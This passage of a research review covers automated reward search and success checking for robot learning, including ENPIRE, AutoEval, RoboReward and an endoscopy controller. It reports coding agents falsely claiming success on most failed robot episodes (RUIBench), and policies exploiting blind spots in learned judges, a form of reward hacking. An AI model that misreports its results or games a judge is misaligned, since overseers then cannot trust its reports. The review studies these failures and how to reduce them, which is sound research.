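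This run's final score was 4.6%, while two others with the same setup but without that verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of the gap may be luck, since identical setups in SEAR often ended with very different scores. The 91% error rate doesn't depend on that comparison. Three failures are also far too few for calibration. Even if they had been a fair sample and the verifier had rejected all three, its true false-acceptance rate could have been as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

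### From these experiments to reward search

None of these experiments searched over reward functions.

| Experiment | What changed | Role of the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Nothing (fixed recordings) | Only tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Policy | Supplied the reward |
| Guan and colleagues, shuffled verdicts | Controller settings | Chose the training data |
| Guan and colleagues, hovers | Controller settings | Only watched |
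| Wang and colleagues | Control program | Told the agent when to stop |

In a reward search, the policy trains on reward code and usually doesn't receive the judge's score. The judge only ranks finished policies and comments on them. This creates much weaker pressure to exploit the judge's errors than in CriticHack, where a single training run used 5,040 scored attempts. The 10.9-point increase in CriticHack is therefore not a good estimate for a search over 80 candidates.

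But choosing among candidates can be enough to cause harm. In another part of CriticHack, Luo and colleagues left the policy's network unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs that steer the policy's behavior. In the two drawer runs with one of their training algorithms, the selector came to choose the inputs with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and task success fell. This resembles picking the best of 24 candidates, except that the selector learned its choice over many attempts.

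*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 methods for judging robot behavior and distinguishes between uses of a judge. Average accuracy matters most when someone uses the judge to rank policies that were developed without access to it, but a single exploitable blind spot can make the score useless when a policy trains against the judge. The first batch of a reward search is a case of ranking. From the second batch on, the language model writes rewards in response to earlier verdicts, so the search increasingly resembles training against the judge.

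Eureka avoids this problem because it ranks candidates by the simulator's measure of the task. Even so, BIRD's human raters found that some high-scoring policies flailed, which is the most direct evidence that a reward search exploits its score. That score came from code, not a vision-language model. Searches with model judges should show an effect in the same direction, but its size remains unmeasured.

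Wan and colleagues also explain why designers accept fallible judges. They compare judges by availability (how easily, early and often they can give verdicts) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). People are credible but expensive. Written rules are easy to apply but need accurate measurements of the scene. Trained models can judge almost any video, and a policy's own confidence is very easy to obtain, but these scores are the least likely to come with evidence that they track the task. A search needs many verdicts, which pushes designers toward the judges with the weakest evidence behind them.

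### What reduces the damage

A judge separate from the agent that did the work catches many of the agent's mistakes. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as robot operators. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it had failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an independent verifier found a fault planted in a program that every test written by the program's builder had missed.

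Li and colleagues describe a system, PyRUA-DataFarm, that enforces this separation when generating robot training data. One agent writes the success judge and freezes it before another writes the controller. The controller must then pass the judge's test from new starting positions, and an independent reviewer examines every recorded episode. Freezing the judge stops anyone from loosening the test to fit the result, but it also keeps any gaps in the test from being fixed.

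A separate judge cannot detect what the image doesn't show. In Guan and colleagues' tray task, adding a second camera was more useful. In the setting with the worst blind spot, requiring the judge to accept an attempt from both views raised the controller's final success from 75.6% to 94.0%. Making the judge stricter was less reliable. It helped in several settings, but in one it discarded about two thirds of the real successes, and final performance fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

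Held-out confirmation trials help guard against choosing a reward that scored well by chance. InterEvolve, for instance, replaces its current best reward only if the new one's improvement on a separate set of trials exceeds the normal variation between runs. But if the same judge scores those trials, a policy that exploits one of the judge's blind spots will pass again.

The new trials also need starting positions that the agent did not choose. In SEAR's experiments on physical robots, practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes a person set up, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had arranged their own practice scenes and rarely produced difficult ones.

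Wan and colleagues suggest using a panel of other judges to check how much of an improvement is real. If $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the gain according to the judge used in training and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ the gain according to judges the policy has never trained against, the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}}}$$

is 1 when the panel confirms the whole gain and 0 when it confirms none of it. A low ratio is a clear warning. A high one is less reassuring, given how often the models in FailBench made the same mistakes.

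Human checks on a sample can reveal errors that all the models share, and they take little time if people check mainly the winners. Watching ten 20-second trials from the winner of each of five rounds takes about 17 minutes. If a person checks 59 randomly chosen acceptances and finds no mistakes, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of acceptances are wrong ($0.95^{59}\approx0.05$).

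A person can also test a judge before any training. Luo and colleagues propose labeling one set of the initial policy's attempts, between 120 and 512 in their studies. The test then compares the judge's average score for each kind of failure with its average score for the attempts that failure could replace. In all nine of their studies, it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, although they made two of the predictions after training. The test covers only failures that the initial policy produces. The hover experiment is a reason to repeat such checks on later policies.

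Physical measurements can show things that are unclear in images. *RUIBench* includes checks computed from robot state and camera measurements, which agreed with people's labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements. In SEAR, some control programs recorded how far the gripper had closed. It had closed on nothing in 78% of failed episodes, but also in 18% of successful ones, presumably because the robot tried again. So gripper width is good evidence about a single grasp but weaker evidence about whether the whole task succeeded.

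When training is in simulation, exact object positions can also help correct a visual judge's errors. Luo and colleagues moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to its starting place, re-rendered the final images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and task success rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the simulator's own measure.

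Code that reads exact positions can still contain mistakes that a search can find. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One success check counted a bottle as placed in the bin after the robot had knocked it off the table.

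## Building automatic resets and success checks on real robots

Engineers can build automatic resets and success checks for a real robot, and coding agents can now do much of that work. This is the best evidence that automated search does not have to stay in simulation. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) equipped eight robot stations with these resets and checks, then left coding agents to improve the robots' skills on the hardware.

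### How ENPIRE equips a task

Each station has two robot arms, several cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The robots have four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into 4-millimeter holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. For each task, an agent first builds three things and revises them based on a person's assessment.

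Safety limits keep the arms within a region large enough for the task. If an arm leaves this region, the trial counts as a failure and the robot resets. The gripper also has a force limit, so the robot stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something.

**The success check** is a program that returns 1 or 0. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent writes the program and tests it on labeled recordings that it may study but not train on. For pin insertion, the agent combined the pin's position in the camera image, the gripper's height and the estimated contact force. For zip-tie fastening, it used two camera views to check that the strap passed through the head, because a single view could be misleading.

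The reset is a program that finds, grasps and moves objects. To reset the graphics card task, the robot locates the slot, pulls the card out while monitoring its grip, and carries it to a parking position. On tasks that depend on precise contact, the program returns the robot to the start of the hardest phase, for example with a pin already held above the hole.

Starting at the hardest phase reduces the need for a dense reward. A policy that begins with the pin above the hole has a fair chance of succeeding early in training, so it can learn from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. But it learns only that phase, and scripted code has to handle everything before it.

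Once the checks and resets are finished, the agents can use them but not change them.

### A search over training methods

In the next stage, the agent tries to raise the success rate without human help. It reads research papers, edits the training code, runs the result on the robot, and studies the recordings. It can train a policy to imitate demonstrations, use reinforcement learning, write a controller by hand, or combine these methods.

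Eureka keeps the learning algorithm fixed and searches for a dense reward. ENPIRE's agents do roughly the reverse. In the notation of the reward design problem, the two searches are

$$\max_{R}\; F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\mathcal{A}}\; F(\mathcal{A}(R_0)),$$

where $R_0$ is the fixed reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A hand-written controller fits the second formula as an algorithm that ignores the reward. On pin insertion, the largest single improvement that Xiao and colleagues highlight came from adding a term that kept the reinforcement-learning policy close to the demonstrations. It raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Adjusting the controller added 1.3 points and changing the batch size 0.9.

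ENPIRE shows that an automated search can reset trials and measure fitness on real hardware. A search over dense rewards could use the same stations, but ENPIRE doesn't show that it would work.

### ENPIRE's results

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied from trial to trial. These experiments date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. By September, Hu and colleagues were using models such as GPT-6 Astra in their robot experiments.

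Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Each robot had its own agent, and the agents shared code and copied one another's successful ideas. The eight robots used more robot time in total, about 16 robot-hours on Push-T compared with five for the single robot. The agents in the larger team also spent more of their time reading each other's work, which left the robots idle more often, and their use of language-model tokens grew faster than the number of robots.

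After the pin insertion task, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked. This summary helped new agents reach a high success rate at seating graphics cards.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, but they count a trial as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries, so the 99% is not the chance of getting a pin in on the first try. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time on each would reach 99% overall ($1-0.56^8$). The attempts are not independent, because the policy can respond to what went wrong, and recovering from a mistake is a useful skill.

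The pin task had a stricter target of 50 successful trials in a row. Such a run is strong evidence of reliability if it comes from one planned test, but weaker evidence if the agent keeps testing until it gets one. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50 trials of a single test, and repeated testing gives it many chances to do so.

Hu and colleagues object that ENPIRE depends on carefully engineered resets, checks and safety monitoring. *RESET* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier practice on real robots for needing custom reset equipment and hours to tens of hours of trials per task. Its method rebuilds a task in simulation from one real demonstration and practices there. The resulting programs succeeded in 80% of 280 real trials. This is a good reason to use simulation where it works, but the engineering on real robots may still be worth the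 effort for a task that nobody can simulate well.

### Test stations that run all day

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human attention an automatic station needs. Its three stations, each with a small robot arm, were built for tasks such as opening a drawer, moving a toy eggplant between a sink and a basket, and folding a cloth. They test existing policies and don't train new ones.

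A person builds the success check by steering the arm for less than ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of successes and failures, enough to fine-tune a small vision-language model. The reset policy is trained on about 100 demonstrations of putting things back, which take up to two hours to record. Another model checks whether each reset worked, and if repeated resets fail, the station messages a person on call. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human effort.

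In one 24-hour run, a station completed about 850 trials with three human interventions. Across six policies and five tasks, the automatic success rates had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from human-run tests. At 850 trials a day, a station could test each of 80 candidate policies ten times in less than a day. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 350 trials per policy, which would take 33 days for all 80, so even a fully automatic station would have to limit long tests to the policies that did best in short ones.

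Some of the station's remaining errors would matter more in a reward search. In three of 50 trials at the sink, the reset failed and the check wrongly recorded a success, so a policy could get credit for doing nothing. Scores also began to drift after about eight hours of continuous running. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues attribute the drift to overheating motors and now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Without these pauses, a search that tested candidates one after another would penalize the later ones.

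The station also repeats any trial in which a motor fails, often because of a hard collision, and leaves the failed trial out of the results. This is reasonable for measuring how well a finished policy does the task. In a reward search, it would remove the penalty for violent movements, and the search could favor a policy that slams into the drawer but still opens it. A search should count those trials as failures.

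ENPIRE's checks also start from only a few minutes of examples, which can't include every failure that a long search will produce. Trying to fool a check before relying on it can reveal gaps. Li and colleagues describe a system, Gym-Anything for Robotics, in which one agent tries to break simulations built by others, using only movements the robot is allowed to make. That agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. The same kind of test on a physical station would take robot time, but much less than running a search with a faulty check.

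### Learned judges on real arms

Building a separate success check for every task takes work, so researchers have also trained general models that score many tasks from video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. Most of the available recordings showed successful demonstrations, so they created failures by pairing the same videos with different instructions or cutting the videos short. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

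They then used the larger model's ratings as the reward for reinforcement learning on a WidowX, a small robot arm. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, or at least 86 trials of up to 70 steps. The table shows success rates over 20 test trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
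| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced large improvements on both tasks. It did worse than human rewards, but with only 20 trials per result, the difference could be due to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, was much less useful, although its average error on the team's benchmark was only moderately higher (0.91 points against 0.67).

A judge that works on one robot may not work elsewhere. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used RoboReward as the training reward on a set of simulated tasks. Success was 55.6% before training and 53.4% after, so RoboReward gave no measurable benefit. Success reached 58.9% with their own progress model and 60.7% with the simulator's exact reward.

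On real robots, Wu, Yuan and colleagues used their model to select training data instead of rewarding each action. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by an existing policy and had the model score them. They gave the best attempts extra weight, cut others off shortly after their score peaked, and discarded the worst. They then trained the policy to imitate what was left. They also repeated the procedure with Qwen3-VL, the general model theirs was based on.

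| Task (successes in 60 trials) | Before | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by the trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Success rates rose on all four tasks with the trained judge, though the gains on the can and the drawer are small enough that they could be due to chance. Using the general model's scores cut the success rate on the drawer task from 47% to 18%, so replacing a person with an untested model can make a policy worse. The experiment needed only 60 recorded attempts per task for training, but it could improve only on behavior that the existing policy already showed at least occasionally.

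Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write both the reward and the success check in a single attempt, with no later revision. A person first describes in words what counts as success and failure. Their system, ARCHIE, then adds a large final payment for success:

$$R_F = 10\,T\,\max(B, 1),$$

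where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in a trial and $B$ is the total of the bonuses for partial progress at the moment of success. The payment is meant to stop a policy from collecting bonuses forever without finishing. With their settings of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, finishing within about 458 steps is worth more than collecting the same bonuses forever, even if the robot earns nothing on the way.

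The formula solves a real problem, but it also trains the policy mainly to satisfy the model-written check. If GPT-4 gets the success criterion wrong, the policy is strongly rewarded for meeting the wrong criterion. Policies trained with ARCHIE's rewards had at least some success in simulation on all ten manipulation tasks and high success rates on most of them. All training took place in simulation, and although Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some of the policies on a real two-armed robot, they give no success rates for it. ARCHIE is therefore evidence about writing rewards and checks, not about searching on hardware.

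### What the successful tasks have in common

These tasks have short trials. A WidowX trial in *AutoEval* lasts about 70 steps, and the station completes one roughly every 100 seconds, including the reset and other delays. If each trial took an hour, the same 850 trials would take five weeks.

Their outcomes are also reversible enough in practice, because restoring or replacing the object is quick and cheap. A robot can push the T-shaped block back, pull out the pin or close the drawer. A cut zip tie has to be replaced, but a new one costs almost nothing.

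Sensors can detect whether an attempt succeeded. A camera can show that a drawer is open, and a force estimate helps to show that a pin is fully seated. The agents needed two camera views for the zip tie, but they did not need a person to judge the result's comfort, politeness or elegance.

These setups can also tolerate failures, which is necessary because the search can identify bad policies only by running them. ENPIRE limits the gripper's force, and AutoEval restarts failed motors on an arm that costs less than $3,500.

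An environment can be reset if its outcomes are reversible, and its fitness function can be queried if trials are short and success is visible. Failures must be tolerable, because nobody can keep resetting and testing a robot that does serious harm. The task must also run hundreds of times in much the same form, or building the automated station will take longer than doing the tests by hand.

These successes show that automating a task doesn't require a good simulator. But researchers choose tasks partly because they are easy to automate, so we can't infer from these successes how many useful tasks have the same features.

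### An endoscope in a silicone phantom

Robotic endoscopy is a harder case because contact is difficult to predict and mistakes on a patient could cause injury. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent develop a controller that guides a flexible camera tube through a 10-millimeter hole in a silicone model. The agent had recordings of two related skills, steering toward a target and moving through a model colon, but no recordings of insertion.

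The researchers suggested aligning the endoscope first and then moving it forward. The agent found support for this in the recordings and wrote a rule that started forward movement after four consecutive predictions called for little bending. The rule behaved sensibly on the recordings, but on the physical endoscope the tube typically lunged forward after 0.15 seconds, and the operator had to stop every attempt. The recordings contained no examples of the situations that the rule created.

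Another test showed that the recordings could be misleading. A program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded action predicted the next action more accurately than the controllers that used the image. It did so only because most movements resembled the ones just before them, and it would have been useless for steering.

The agent then trained a new controller and improved it using the results of physical attempts.

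| Version | Successful insertions | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on recordings | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 of 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 of 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 of 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 of 21 | 0 |

Version 2 learned by imitating the two successes of version 1. Later versions also learned from failures. The program trained them not to advance in situations like the final part of each failed attempt, or the moments when the tube pushed forward while bending sharply. A separate series of controllers that learned only from its own successes never did better than 3 of 21. Ng and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures, because the two series also differed in their instructions and motor settings.

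Endoscopy in the silicone model has all four features that helped the other tasks: an attempt is short, the operator can pull the tube back out, a successful insertion is easy to see, and a lunge injures nobody. Reviewers who later watched the videos agreed with every success and failure the operator had recorded. The whole sequence in the table took 100 attempts. A person performed each reset, authorized each movement, labeled the result and held the emergency stop, but a station could probably automate the resets and labeling.

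Without further training, Version 4 also succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts in a second set of windpipes from slaughtered pigs. Two people who steered the endoscope by remote control, one experienced and one a novice, succeeded in all 21 of theirs. The controller's skill carried over from silicone to tissue but was still well short of human performance. No hospital could accept, in a living patient, the 21 emergency stops that came before the safer versions, so the early part of this search has to be done on a physical model.

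### A home robot

Tidying a living room only partly meets the conditions. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes and making a comparable mess afterward takes another ten. A robot running day and night would complete 72 trials a day, so ten trials for each of 80 policies would take 11 days instead of one. The robot could scatter the toys itself, but it could not retrieve one from behind a heavy sofa. Cameras may not see every object. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues list room-scale resets, partly hidden scenes and safe operation as open problems for testing mobile robots.

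A designer can make a task easier to reset and check automatically by dividing it into parts. Opening a drawer or putting a toy in a box takes seconds, and a robot at a fixed station can undo either one. The designer could also use unbreakable objects, place cameras where they can see the result, and start each trial at the difficult moment, as ENPIRE does. Searching over rewards for these parts looks feasible with current equipment.

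The finished policy would then have to work in homes that look different from the station. AutoEval keeps its lighting constant and does not test changes in camera angle, background clutter or table surface, so its score would be weak evidence of performance in another house. The designer would need to test the policy at several varied stations and then, under supervision, in a few real homes. The designer would also need to test the transitions between parts of the job, because a robot that can open a drawer from a good starting position may arrive at the drawer in a bad one.

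### Patient care

Bathing a patient meets none of the four conditions: it has no reset or measurable score, each bath takes a long time, and the robot cannot be allowed to hurt people during the search. ENPIRE allows eight retries, which is harmless when the robot is handling a pin, but a patient would feel every failed attempt.

Some of the work could still move to a test station, where a robot could practice wiping a mannequin's arm or guiding it into a sleeve, with sensors to measure pressure on the skin and cameras to check the result. Trials would be short, resets would be possible and mistakes would damage only equipment. Researchers could use these measurements to reject policies that press too hard or miss part of the arm, but not to determine which of two safe policies a frightened or confused patient would find easier to bear.

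Patients and the people who care for them have to judge whether a policy provides good care. A hospital might ask for their judgment after a few closely supervised trials of a policy that has already passed the physical tests, but it could not collect the hundreds of comparisons that a reward search would use. The automated search can therefore optimize what the mannequin's sensors measure, and people can judge the resulting policy.
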